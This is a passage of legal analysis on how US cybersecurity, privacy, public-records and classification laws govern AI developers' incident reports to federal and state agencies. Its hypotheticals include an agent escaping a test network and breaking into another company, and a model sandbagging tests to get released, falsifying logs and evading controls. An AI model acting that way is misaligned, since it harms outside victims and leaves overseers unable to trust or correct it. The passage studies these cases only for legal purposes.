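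Anthropic was the first company to come forward. It contacted the government late but on its own initiative, and the Force responded the same day with a public statement about "fraudulent use" of government systems. Other developers may have concluded that they should report faster, but also that Anthropic would have drawn less attention in October if it had said nothing.

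## Which laws permit and protect sharing with the federal government

A frontier developer needs no special permission to tell the FBI that someone broke into its servers. Reporting gets harder when the evidence includes customers' conversations, when the same facts could help somebody sue the company, or when a journalist could later ask the agency for a copy. Congress has dealt with each problem, but in separate statutes and mostly before AI agents existed. A company's protection therefore depends on what it sends and to which office.

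### What the 2015 Act covers

Section 1503 of title 6 of the U.S. Code allows a company to share cyber threat indicators and defensive measures with the government or other companies for a cybersecurity purpose, "notwithstanding any other provision of law". A defensive measure is a tool or technique for blocking an attack, such as a firewall rule that blocks a certain address. The override lets a company share an indicator during an attack without first having lawyers check every privacy statute.

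Section 650 of Title 6 of the U.S. Code defines a cybersecurity threat as an action on or through a computer system that "may result in an unauthorized effort" to harm the confidentiality, integrity, availability or security of a system or its data. The attack doesn't have to succeed, and the definition doesn't require a human attacker. It excludes conduct that the First Amendment protects and conduct that only violates consumer terms of service or a consumer licence, such as letting a friend use a chatbot account against the rules.

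A cyber threat indicator is information "necessary to describe or identify" any of the following:

- malicious reconnaissance, such as a stranger probing a network for weak points
- a method of defeating a security control or exploiting a vulnerability
- a vulnerability itself
- a method of tricking a legitimate user into letting an attacker in
- malicious command and control, the remote channel through which an attacker runs machines it has taken over
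- the harm an incident caused or could cause, including a description of any stolen information
- any other attribute of a threat, if no other law prohibits disclosing it

Because of the word "necessary", a company can share the address an intruder came from but not a whole month of server logs. The final item covers only facts that the company could lawfully disclose anyway, so the override does not expand what it can share under that item.

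Before sharing an indicator, the company must remove anything it knows to be personal information that isn't directly related to the threat, or use software that does so. For example, under guidance that the Homeland Security and Justice departments first issued in 2016, a company reporting a phishing email can share the sender's address and the malicious link but should remove the recipients' names. The duty depends on what the company knows when it shares, so it doesn't have to investigate whether an unfamiliar string of characters identifies somebody.

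### Through Homeland Security to the FBI and the NSA

Section 1504 of the U.S. Code requires the Department of Homeland Security to run a process that accepts indicators from anyone in real time and passes them on automatically. The U.S. Code (2023) lists the recipients as the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, Justice and the Treasury, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The FBI is part of Justice, the NSA is part of Defense and CAISI is part of Commerce, so one submission should in principle reach every agency that needs it. The recipients can delay or alter an indicator in transit only through controls that all seven of their heads have agreed on and that apply equally to all of them.

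CISA operates the process, but companies have used it less and less. Homeland Security's inspector general reported in 2024 that the number of indicators passing through it fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022.

The route also determines whether the Act shields the company from lawsuits. When a company shares indicators with the government by email, web form or automated feed, section 1505 of the U.S. Code protects it only if it uses the Homeland Security process. A developer that emails an indicator directly to CAISI or the NSA may still share it but loses the shield. That is awkward because the October practices call for developers to send reports of control incidents to those two offices.

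The Act makes an exception for discussing an indicator with any federal agency once the company has shared it, if the purpose is to describe the threat or develop a defence. So a developer could file an indicator with CISA and then discuss it with the NSA the same night. A regulated company may also talk to its own regulator directly, but frontier developers have no such regulator.

The president can designate a second agency to receive indicators, with 30 days' notice to Congress. The law bars him from choosing the Defense Department, including the NSA. Commerce is eligible, so Trump could make CAISI an official entry point. That wouldn't help much, though, because CAISI mainly wants explanations of why a model behaved as it did, and those rarely count as indicators.

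### What the shield covers

If a company shares an indicator according to the Act's terms, a court must promptly dismiss any lawsuit over the sharing. A customer who sued a developer for giving CISA his server's address would therefore lose. The same rule applies to lawsuits over a company's monitoring of its own systems for cybersecurity purposes. This protection doesn't cover the incident itself, so the owner of a database that an agent broke into can still sue the developer for the break-in.

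The government must withhold indicators from public-records requests, and sharing them doesn't waive trade secret protection or legal privilege. The government may use them only for cybersecurity, dealing with a specific threat of death, serious injury or serious economic harm, protecting children, and pursuing a list of crimes. The list includes espionage, theft of trade secrets and computer fraud, so it suits an investigation into stolen model weights well.

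The same list should worry a developer whose agent escaped, because the computer fraud it covers includes violations of section 1030 of title 18, the main federal hacking law. Prosecutors who thought the developer had been reckless would obviously consider that law, and the Act lets them use the company's own indicators against it.

Federal, state and local governments may not use a shared indicator to regulate a company's "lawful activities", including through enforcement actions. Agencies with specific authority over cybersecurity may still draw on indicators when they write rules. The word "lawful" weakens the protection when a developer would most want it, because a state attorney general could argue that breaking into someone else's database was not lawful.

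The Act also exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange indicators. The exemption covers much of what members of the Frontier Model Forum might tell one another about stolen passwords and hostile servers, but not a warning that a new model has alarming biological capabilities. Section 1507 leaves existing agreements in place, so a developer that promised a business customer strict confidentiality could face a dispute over whether that promise takes precedence over the Act's liability protection.

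The Act doesn't require anyone to share information, and it doesn't allow agencies to demand it or to make a contract conditional on receiving indicators. The Super Intelligence Force therefore could not have based its October demand on the Act.

### Four reports tested against the definitions

Suppose a developer wants to send CISA a report about each of these events.

| Event | Is there a cybersecurity threat? | What the developer could share as indicators | Where protection stops |
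|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder copies model weights | Yes, an unauthorized effort against confidentiality | How the intruder got in, the flaw or stolen login it used, the address of the receiving server, a description of the stolen files | Lawsuits over the developer's poor security |
| An account uses a model to write attack code | Yes, if the code may lead to an attack on someone's system | The code, the method of attack, the addresses the code contacts | Full conversations, and probably the account holder's name and payment details |
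| An agent breaks into an outside company | Probably yes, since the definition doesn't require a human attacker | The flaw the agent exploited, its route out of the test network, the harm to the victim | The agent's instructions, most of its reasoning, the victim's lawsuit, a possible prosecution |
| A model deceives its developer and breaches no system | Usually no | Usually nothing | Nearly the whole report |

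The theft is the easiest case, as one would expect from a law that Congress wrote about hackers.

The attack code can qualify even if the gang has only drafted its ransomware when the developer notices, because an action that "may result in" an unauthorized effort is enough. The gang also broke the chatbot's terms of service, but the exclusion for such violations applies only when breaking the terms is all that happened. The account holder's identity may help the FBI more than anything else in the report, but it fits none of the specific categories comfortably. It qualifies as a general "attribute" of the threat only if no other law forbids the disclosure, and the Stored Communications Act may forbid it.

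The definition seems to cover the escaped agent's attack. Nobody authorized the access, the victim's data lost its confidentiality, and Congress defined the threat as an action without mentioning who performs it. A lawyer could argue that software makes no "effort" and that the definition assumes a person with a purpose, but this argument seems weak. The bigger limit is on what information the definition covers. The October practices call for an explanation of why the agent did what it did, and that explanation may be in thousands of lines of reasoning and the details of its training, which aren't necessary to describe the attack.

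Reports about a deceptive model get almost no legal protection. If a model deliberately underperforms on a test so that its developer will release it, there is no cybersecurity threat, because no one has tampered with an information system. That could change if the model falsified its activity logs, which affects the integrity of information, or if the developer learned how the model got around a control that also guards the network. The developer could then share the method, but it would have to leave out the conversation in which the model explained itself, which CAISI would probably want to read first.

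According to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported on 20 November that experts see uncertainty about liability as a key reason companies hesitate to share information about AI tools. The GAO also reported that the 2015 Act's age makes AI-specific threats difficult to report. That is true of deception and misbehaviour, but the Act's definitions work well for stolen weights.

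### The lapses and the December deadline

Congress passed the Act with a ten-year term ending on 30 September 2025 and has since renewed it only for short periods. The Act lapsed from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and from 31 January to 3 February 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times, which cites CISA's guidance. The next extension ran to the end of September 2026. A stopgap funding bill then moved the expiry date to 11 December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

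In early December 2026, the Act was in force but due to lapse after 11 December unless Congress extended it again. The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026) described negotiations over a stopgap bill that would last into late March. That bill could also extend the Act, as September's did, but its contents were not yet settled.

The annual defence bill could also renew the Act. The House version would extend it through 2035, and 35 business associations wrote to negotiators on 1 November asking them to keep that provision. The Senate version has no extension. Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, wants any long renewal to include limits on CISA that he says would protect free speech, according to *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*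 (Starks, 2026). Trump's cyber officials have asked for an extension without changes. Paul's objection has little to do with threat indicators, so the standoff is frustrating for the companies that share them. Starks also notes that the defence bill often passes around the turn of the year, so even a ten-year renewal could arrive after another lapse.

The House provision would also add a definition of AI to the Act and address AI that companies use strictly for cybersecurity, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). This would help a bank that uses AI to detect intruders, but on that description it wouldn't bring a deceptive model within the definition of a threat.

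During a lapse, companies can still share whatever other laws allow, but they lose the override of other laws, the liability shield, the antitrust exemption and the automatic protection from public-records requests. Under Section 1510, anything a company shared while the Act was in force stays protected. A developer that discovers a theft on 10 December therefore has a good reason to file with CISA that day.

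How much a lapse changes behaviour is uncertain. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group through which security companies exchange intelligence, hasn't seen much change in sharing, according to Bureaucracy Times. Errol Weiss of the health sector's sharing center reported a drop, mostly in what companies told the government. Both accounts can be true, because members of an established group trust one another and have their own agreements. Frontier developers are in a similar position, so during a lapse they would probably keep talking through the Forum but become more careful about what they tell CISA.

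### Customers' conversations

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts companies that offer communication or computing services to the public. Under section 2702 of title 18, these companies may not knowingly disclose the contents of customers' communications to anyone unless an exception applies. They also may not volunteer other customer records, such as names, payment details and login times, to the government. They may give those records to private parties, so a developer could tell a competitor whose account the ransomware gang had used but might not be able to tell the FBI.

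Several exceptions matter for AI incidents:

- Consent. The user can agree to the disclosure, which a criminal is unlikely to do.
- Legal process. The FBI can get a warrant for conversations, and a court order or subpoena for certain records.
- The company's own protection. A developer may disclose what is necessary to protect its own rights or property.
- Accidental discovery. A company may give police contents that it came across inadvertently and that seem to concern a crime.
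- Emergencies. A company may disclose contents or records to a government body if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay.

The exception that lets a developer share information to protect itself covers a customer who uses an account to try to steal model weights. It fits the hospital case poorly, because the property in danger belongs to the hospital. The exception for information discovered by accident also fits poorly, because developers scan accounts for misuse on purpose.

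The remaining option is the emergency exception. If the ransomware has shut down a hospital's intensive care unit, or the developer honestly believes it is about to, the developer may immediately give the FBI the conversations that relate to the emergency, but it doesn't have to. The exception doesn't apply to a bank, where the danger is only to money. If the danger has passed, the FBI needs a warrant.

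While the 2015 Act is in force, a company can still share the technical parts of a conversation, such as the ransomware code and the address it contacts. These are indicators, and the Act overrides the Stored Communications Act's limits on sharing them. If the 2015 Act lapses, the company will need an exception to the Stored Communications Act to share these parts too.

### Whether AI chat falls under the 1986 Act

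Lawyers disagree about whether any of these limits apply to AI chatbots. Congress applied them to "electronic communication services", which let users send or receive messages, and "remote computing services", which offer the public computer storage or processing. A chatbot carries messages between people only when several of them share a conversation, but it processes what the customer submits, which sounds a lot like remote computing.

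But the ban on disclosing contents applies to a remote computing service only if it holds the material solely to provide storage or processing and has no authority to look at it for other purposes. Many developers' terms let them train models on consumer conversations, and almost all let them check for misuse. A California appeals court reasoned in 2024 that Snap and Meta fell outside the 1986 Act because they could use customers' content for their own business. The state's Supreme Court then agreed to review the decision, so it may not stand. The appeals court's reasoning would put ordinary chatbot accounts outside the Act, but it might leave business accounts inside, since developers usually promise not to train on their data.

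A developer could also argue that it is the other party to the conversation, because someone who writes to a company's chatbot has written to the company, and the recipient of a message can disclose it. But most people who use a chatbot to edit a letter don't think they're corresponding with OpenAI, and a court might be reluctant to give their drafts less protection than documents in an online folder.

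No appellate court appears to have decided whether the Act covers AI chat services. Until one does, a careful developer will behave as though it does, because a customer who wins a lawsuit under the Act receives at least $1,000 and a mistake could involve thousands of customers. Under its published policy, OpenAI requires a warrant before giving police the contents of chats, as the Act would require. The uncertainty mostly causes delay. If the gang has finished its attack and nobody's life is at risk, the developer will send the code through CISA and wait for a warrant before sharing the rest.

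### When monitoring becomes a government search

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches by the government and doesn't restrict private companies. If a developer's staff read a customer's conversations on their own initiative and then call the FBI, a court will normally admit what they found. But the amendment does apply if the company was acting as an instrument of the government. To decide this, courts usually look at whether officials knew about and encouraged the search, and whether the company meant to help the police or had purposes of its own.

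The Supreme Court took a fairly broad view of when a private search counts as government action in *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989). Federal rules allowed but did not require railways to test certain employees for drugs and alcohol. The Court still applied the Fourth Amendment because the government had removed every legal obstacle to the tests, barred railways from bargaining away their power to test, made its preference for testing plain and arranged to share the results.

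A criminal defendant could make the same argument about the 2015 Act, which authorizes companies to monitor their systems despite any other law and protects them from lawsuits when they do. The argument would probably fail because companies can choose whether to monitor and have obvious reasons to protect their own networks.

The law on child abuse imagery offers a closer comparison. Section 2258A of title 18 requires online services to report such images when they learn of them, but expressly doesn't require them to search. Courts have generally held, partly for that reason, that the companies' scans are private searches, not government ones. A law requiring AI developers to report misuse they had already discovered should likewise not turn their monitoring into a government search. The October demand for incident reports probably doesn't either, since the Force's leaders asked for disclosure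 and didn't tell companies which customers to watch.

The risk would be much greater if officials specified the search. Suppose an FBI agent asked a developer to read everything a named account writes from now on, or the government made scanning for certain subjects a condition of releasing a model. The company's employees would be acting for the government, and a judge could exclude the evidence unless the agent had a warrant. The FBI can avoid this by telling the company to preserve the account's records and then asking a judge for a warrant. Section 2703 allows preservation for 90 days, renewable once.

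Automated detection can also create a warrant problem. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software flagged four images in a customer's email and reported them without any employee looking at them. A government agent then opened the files without a warrant, and the federal appeals court for the western states held that he had gone beyond Google's private search. The federal appeals court in Cincinnati had ruled the opposite way in a similar case a year earlier. AI developers also rely on software to flag suspicious conversations, so having an employee read a flagged conversation before the company sends it would help prosecutors.

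These rules protect customers, so they have little bearing on a control incident inside a developer's own test network. They also give foreign hackers limited protection, because the Supreme Court held in 1990 that the Fourth Amendment didn't cover a search of a foreigner's property abroad when he had no real connection to the United States.

### Public-records requests

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request a federal agency's records, and the agency must release them unless an exemption applies. Apart from the exemption for classified records, exemptions 3 and 4 matter most to a developer that reports to CISA or CAISI.

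Exemption 3 covers information that another federal statute requires or specifically allows agencies to withhold. The 2015 Act requires agencies to withhold the indicators in a developer's report, so CISA must refuse a journalist's request for them. The exemption doesn't cover the rest of the report.

Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information that they get from outside the government. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and the government receives it under an assurance of privacy. A developer that wants this protection should mark its report as confidential and get the agency's assurance of privacy in writing. A 1987 executive order also requires agencies to notify a company before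 releasing material it has marked, and the company can sue to stop the release.

A description of how a developer trains its models is clearly commercial, but an account of an agent breaking into someone's database may not be. In 2023 the federal appeals court in Washington, which hears many of these cases, held that the information itself must be commercial, and that it isn't enough for its release to hurt a company's business. A developer worried mainly about embarrassment therefore can't rely on exemption 4 to protect the whole report, and a report to CAISI about a model's deception may not qualify for any other exemption.

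Companies that report to CISA can also seek protection under the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002. The law protects information about the security of critical infrastructure that a company volunteers to Homeland Security with a written statement asking for protection. Under section 650 of Title 6 of the U.S. Code, this includes information about actual or threatened attacks, weaknesses and repairs, as long as it isn't normally public. Once CISA accepts it as "protected critical infrastructure information", officials can't release it under federal or state records laws. If the company submitted it in good faith, nobody may use it directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's consent. Federal employees who leak it can go to prison.

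The protection against lawsuits makes this option more attractive than the 2015 Act for a developer that fears being sued by victims. But the protection covers only the copy the developer submitted. A victim who sues can still demand the original logs from the developer, and prosecutors can use the submission in a criminal case.

It's also doubtful that a frontier model counts as critical infrastructure, which federal law defines as systems so vital that losing them would debilitate security, the economy or public health. A power company that an agent broke into would easily qualify. A developer reporting the same break-in could argue, probably correctly, that its report concerns the power company's security. If the agent had broken into a small online shop, neither company's report would concern critical infrastructure.

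### A state's promise in federal hands

The states' public-records exemptions for incident reports don't bind a federal agency that receives a copy, even though New York's expressly covers reports that its office sends to other bodies. Exemption 3 of the federal Freedom of Information Act, which covers records that another statute protects from disclosure, doesn't apply to records protected only by state law, because courts read "statute" to mean an act of Congress.

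Exemption 4 could still cover the commercial parts, since the information came from the developer through the state. The state's confidentiality rule would help show that the developer expected privacy, but wouldn't settle whether an account of an injury is "commercial".

Cal OES could get stronger protection for some of the content of a report. State agencies count as non-federal entities under the 2015 Act, so Cal OES could send any indicators in the report through the Homeland Security process, and federal officials would then have to withhold them. However, California asks developers for only a short and plain statement, which may contain no indicators. Cal OES could ask developers to attach technical details separately.

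California requires officials to weigh a developer's trade secrets before they forward a report, but doesn't control what the recipient does with it. A federal agency could pass the report to prosecutors, and a congressional committee could demand it. A written agreement between Cal OES and CISA could limit further sharing within the executive branch, but it couldn't override the Freedom of Information Act or bind Congress.

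### The 2022 incident reporting Act

CIRCIA, the 2022 Act, will make some of this voluntary sharing mandatory, but only after CISA's final rule takes effect. The White House was still reviewing the rule on 11 November 2026, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026), and the final terms were unknown. CISA had already missed a statutory deadline of October 2025.

CISA's April 2024 proposal would cover OpenAI, Anthropic and Google because they are far above the small-business size limits. Smaller companies would have to report if they met criteria for their sector. For the IT sector, these include knowingly providing information technology to the federal government.

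A young laboratory with billions of dollars in investment and almost no sales might have no duty to report the theft of valuable model weights unless it sold to the government or met another of the criteria. The size limits depend on revenue or number of employees, neither of which measures how powerful a model is. CISA could close this gap in the final text by adding a criterion based on computing power, as the state laws do.

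The reporting duty would cover stolen model weights but few control incidents. A covered developer generally wouldn't have to report a model that deceived it without breaching anything. It generally wouldn't have to report the misuse of its chatbot against a hospital either, because the incident happened to the hospital.

The proposal would also require companies to keep logs and other evidence for at least two years after reporting. For AI incidents, this could matter almost as much as the report, because companies often keep ordinary logs for only about 90 days.

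Reports under the 2022 Act get more protection than indicators do under the 2015 Act. Nobody can sue a company for submitting a report, and neither the report nor documents the company created solely to prepare it can be used as evidence in a trial. Regulators can't use information they obtained only through the report to take action against the company, and this ban isn't limited to "lawful" activities, as the 2015 Act's is. The ban doesn't apply if a regulator lets companies satisfy its own reporting rules by filing with CISA. The report is exempt from public-records requests, and CISA must make its contents available to other appropriate federal agencies within 24 hours, a deadline the state laws lack.

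Congress extended the same protections to voluntary reports of cyber incidents. It tied only the mandatory reports to the start date in CISA's rule, so the protections for voluntary ones seem to apply already, though the final rule may clarify this. If that reading is right, a developer whose agent broke into another company could describe the break-in to CISA today without creating a document that the victim could use in court. The protection also doesn't expire in December. It would still not cover a report about a model that deceived its developer but left every system intact, because the Act doesn't count that as a cyber incident. The relief that the Super Intelligence Force proposed in November wouldn't help either, since it concerned cyberattacks.

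## Classification, clearances and release to other governments

The legal protections for a report to CISA or CAISI restrict the agency that receives it, so the developer can normally still describe the same events to its customers, a newspaper or another government. The protections don't make the report classified, and federal officials can't classify a company's own information just because they have a copy. They can classify what they add to it, which may be what the company most wants to know.

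### What officials can classify

The Information Security Oversight Office, which oversees the classification system from within the National Archives, publishes the rules as *Executive Order 13526* (2009). President Obama signed the order, and no later order appears to have replaced it. FOIA Wiki's *Exemption 1*, a reference page on public-records law, calls it the current governing order. Officials can classify information only if it meets four conditions:

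- An official with the authority to classify makes the decision.
- The government owns or controls the information, or produced it or had it produced.
- The information belongs to one of eight categories, which include intelligence sources and methods, scientific or technological matters relating to national security, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems.
- The official can identify or describe the damage to national security that a leak could reasonably be expected to cause.

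A developer's account of how an intruder copied its weights fails the second condition, because the company wrote it and the logs behind it are on the company's servers. Information produced "for" the government usually means work by contractors. A lawyer could argue that it also includes a report a company writes to answer a federal demand, but that argument wouldn't cover the logs.

The copy CISA holds is a harder case because an agency controls its own files. An official could perhaps mark that copy Secret and stop colleagues from passing it on, but this would not affect the company's copy. The Defense Department's classification manual, which applies to the NSA, is stricter about private research. It generally bars officials from classifying research done without access to classified information unless the government first acquires a proprietary interest in it.

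An agency's own analysis meets the second condition. If the NSA writes a paper matching the intruder's server to a foreign intelligence service, the government produced the paper and can classify it, even though the server's address came from the company. Officials can also classify a compilation of unclassified facts if the facts together reveal something new. For example, if three developers each report a failed login from a different address, a list showing that one foreign service controls all three addresses could be classified Secret.

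Officials may not classify information to hide a violation of law, restrain competition or spare an organization embarrassment, so an agency can't classify a control incident as a favour to the developer. If there is significant doubt about whether information needs protection, officials must leave it unclassified. But this second rule gives nobody a right to enforce it in court, so compliance depends mostly on the officials themselves.

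### When the company's own copy is restricted

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, data on the design of atomic weapons or the production of weapons material is "Restricted Data" from the moment it exists, whoever created it. If a user got a model to produce a workable warhead design, the developer's transcript could be Restricted Data, and emailing it to CISA could be illegal. No court seems to have decided whether the Act covers a model's output. Courts have also rarely tested the government's power over private citizens under the Act since 1979, when the government won an order stopping *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere. A developer in this position should phone the Energy Department before sending anything.

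Patent secrecy orders are much less likely to matter, because one would affect an incident report only if the report described something the developer had tried to patent, such as a training method. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office can order an inventor to keep an invention secret if a defence agency concludes that publication would harm national security. The order lasts up to a year, is renewable, and applies even if the government has no stake in the invention.

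A company can also agree to secrecy by contract. CAISI's testing agreements already allow work in classified settings. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes a separate process in which the NSA, CISA and the Treasury test models' hacking abilities against a classified benchmark. Developers can volunteer a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The terms include confidentiality and nondisclosure, and the agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". If a model misbehaved during such a test, the test record would belong to the government, and the developer might learn only part of what happened.

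The administration finalized the terms of its framework for testing AI models by early August 2026 but was still keeping them confidential in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or say who took part.

Some developers also run their models on classified networks. The Pentagon signed agreements for this with eight companies in May 2026, including OpenAI and Google, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. If an agent broke its limits there, the logs would be on government computers, and the developer's engineers would need clearances to read them. Under Executive Order 13526, a government contractor that originates information it believes should be classified must protect it and send it to the relevant agency, which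 has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. This rule seems aimed at work done for the government, though the text includes no such limit.

Even an unclassified report can be subject to export controls. Homeland Security Newswire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* argues that a model's output can sometimes count as controlled technology. A developer might therefore need a licence to show a foreign employee a transcript from a weapons or hacking test, even within the United States.

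### Following one theft report

Suppose an intruder uses an engineer's stolen login to copy a developer's model weights to a rented server abroad. On the first day, the developer files an unclassified report with CISA that gives the login, the server's address and the names of the files. It also sends Cal OES a short account, although nobody was hurt and California law doesn't require one.

The address reaches the NSA through the Homeland Security process, and an analyst there finds it in intercepted messages between officers of a foreign intelligence service. On the third day, the NSA names the service in a Top Secret report and says the weights have reached a military laboratory. It has to protect the finding because publishing it would reveal that the NSA reads those officers' messages. The company's own report is still unclassified.

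| Recipient | What officials can share | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The company | Addresses to block and traces to look for; the foreign service's name, but only with cleared staff | Uncleared engineers and executives get only the first part |
| Competitors | The same traces, in a warning that leaves out the victim's name | Their cleared staff also need a reason to know more |
| Cal OES | An unclassified summary, or a Secret version for cleared officials | State clearances normally stop at Secret |
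| Congress | The full finding, usually through the intelligence committees | Members don't need clearances, but their staff do |

A classified briefing can restrict what the company can say. Anyone who summarizes classified information must carry its markings over to the new document. If the security chief learns the foreign service's name from the NSA, she can't add it to the Cal OES report or share it with competitors through the Frontier Model Forum. Her engineers can still share the name if they worked it out themselves from the intruder's tools. The company should therefore keep a dated record of what it knew before the briefing.

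California's copy of the incident report stays under California law. A 2010 executive order set up a program for clearing state, local and private-sector staff, and governors can get access to classified information without a background investigation. An agency can generally share another agency's classified report with cleared state officials without asking, unless the agency that wrote it requires prior permission, as the NSA probably would here. Cal OES might then have a report of the theft but not know that a foreign military has the model.

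The law requires the executive branch to keep the intelligence committees informed of intelligence activities, but those committees don't handle most AI legislation. Unless someone arranged a briefing, members of the House Energy and Commerce Committee could vote on an incident reporting bill without knowing about a theft that would be the strongest evidence for it.

In an emergency, agency heads can authorize the disclosure of classified information to people without clearances to respond to "an imminent threat to life" or "in defense of the homeland". They must limit the amount of information and the number of people who receive it, and the information remains classified. If thieves were about to use a stolen model against a hospital, the rule would clearly allow an agency to warn the hospital. If the theft posed no immediate danger to life, the agency would have to justify disclosure as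 homeland defense, which is harder to argue.

### Unclassified summaries and public records

Officials are expected to keep documents at the lowest possible classification level. Executive Order 13526 requires them, whenever practicable, to put a small amount of classified material in a separate addendum or prepare an unclassified version. The 2015 Act also requires procedures for sharing classified indicators with cleared company staff and declassified ones more widely. Agencies can warn developers without a classified briefing, as they did in the joint advisory on model extraction, in which an outsider copies a model's abilities by querying it.

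In 2025, the National Nuclear Security Administration gave Anthropic a list of warning signs at a classification level the company's technical staff could receive. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier that separates dangerous nuclear conversations from harmless ones, and its staff didn't need to know the weapons secrets behind it.

A summary leaves out the evidence, and a security team that receives an address without an explanation may give it low priority. If the team knew that a foreign military had the model's weights, it might also look for an accomplice on the staff. An official could help a great deal by saying how urgent the warning is, even if the source has to stay secret.

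Exemption 1 of the Freedom of Information Act lets an agency withhold properly classified records, so a journalist who asked for the NSA's finding would not get it. If a record's existence is classified, the agency can refuse to confirm or deny that it has the record. It can also classify a document after a request arrives, if nobody has properly released it before and the agency head, the deputy or a designated senior official takes part in the decision. Courts can review these decisions but usually defer to the agency on national security.

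Information normally stays classified for 10 years unless the classifying official can set an earlier date, and officials can extend this to 25 years. The public might therefore not learn that a model was stolen in 2026 until long after it was obsolete, unless the company disclosed the theft.

CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws* describes legislation proposed by the Pentagon that would let the defense secretary withhold "controlled unclassified information", a label for sensitive material that doesn't meet the standard for classification. If Congress passed it, the power could cover developers' reports held by the NSA, including accounts of control incidents that contain no commercial secrets.

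### Who has a clearance

There are no published figures for how many people at frontier developers or in the state offices that receive AI incident reports can see classified information. About four million people in the United States are eligible for access, but most serve in the armed forces or work for federal agencies or defence contractors.

To see classified information, a person needs a favourable decision on eligibility, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know. Employees can't apply for a clearance on their own, because an agency has to sponsor it. The need to know also has to relate to a government function. Government contractors meet this requirement easily, but it is less clear that a company protecting its own servers does. Under Executive Order 13526, the "U.S. entities" that agencies may give classified material to include private companies that are part of critical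 infrastructure. Many power companies have cleared staff for this reason, but an AI developer's status is less certain.

Developers have been recruiting people with intelligence experience. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, notes that OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI and that Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA, sits on its board. Anthropic's national security advisory council includes David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA. These people know whom to contact in government, but access to classified information normally ends with the job that required it. Executive Order 13526 lets agencies show former senior appointees material they handled in office, but this exception doesn't cover intelligence about a new theft.

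Citizenship is another obstacle. Non-citizens can get only limited access to classified information, and only in rare cases, yet many of the researchers who best understand a stolen model are foreign nationals. In June 2026, the Commerce Department required a licence for any foreign person to use Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic couldn't screen its users by nationality, so it shut off access for everyone, including its own foreign employees, until the department lifted the rule on 30 June. A classified briefing would also exclude those foreign employees.

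In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA 120 days from June to develop partnerships with willing companies to protect advanced AI. The partnerships may include sharing threat intelligence, help with vetting staff, joint exercises, and technical support like that given to defence contractors. The memorandum doesn't promise clearances, but help with vetting could make them quicker to obtain and let foreign researchers keep working on sensitive models without one.

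### For and against bringing developers inside

*Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, argues that the government should share more with AI companies because they can't match a foreign intelligence service alone and the government may know about an operation before its target does. The article proposes unclassified warnings and classified briefings like those that critical infrastructure companies receive. It also calls for the president to make AI and advanced computing a critical infrastructure sector with its own lead agency. This designation would settle much of the doubt about developers' eligibility.

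If developers' cleared staff knew which parts of a theft interested the NSA, they could also search their logs for those parts first. The article warns that Chinese hackers could come to know more about unreleased American models than US security officials do. A cleared group at each developer could explain a new model's abilities to officials before anyone stole it.

Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, objects to relying on secret evaluations. She accepts that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from learning which attacks the government can detect, but notes that developers without clearances may not learn how their models scored and that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress. Classification could also keep developers from learning about incidents. If CAISI and the NSA classified their analysis of why an agent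 escaped, other developers might repeat the test that went wrong.

Officials also classify too much. In an August 2026 notice cited by ExecutiveGov, the Air Force blamed outdated programs for high error rates and frequent overclassification. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* argues that the practice keeps the public and lawmakers from seeing whether the government's conduct is lawful. A finding about a developer's carelessness could stay secret only because it was in the same document as an intercepted message.

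A company that came to depend on classified warnings could also lose them in an unrelated dispute with the government, because agencies can withdraw access. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026, during their dispute over autonomous weapons, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). Under the June memorandum, agencies can end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, though they can grant waivers of up to a year for purposes such as sharing threat intelligence.

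Employees who want to speak out would also face more legal risk. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, he warned publicly that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. A clearance wouldn't have stopped him from giving that opinion. But if his evidence had come from a classified test, publishing it could have been a crime, and California's whistleblower law couldn't have authorized it. Staff with access to the most sensitive intelligence also have to submit related writing for government review before publishing it, even after they leave.

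Cleared employees can still challenge a classification decision internally, and contractors' employees can take classified concerns to an inspector general or, under set procedures, to the intelligence committees. These routes help an employee who wants an agency to act, but not one who thinks the public should decide. A cautious employee might also stay silent about unclassified facts, because it can be hard to remember which meeting a fact came from.

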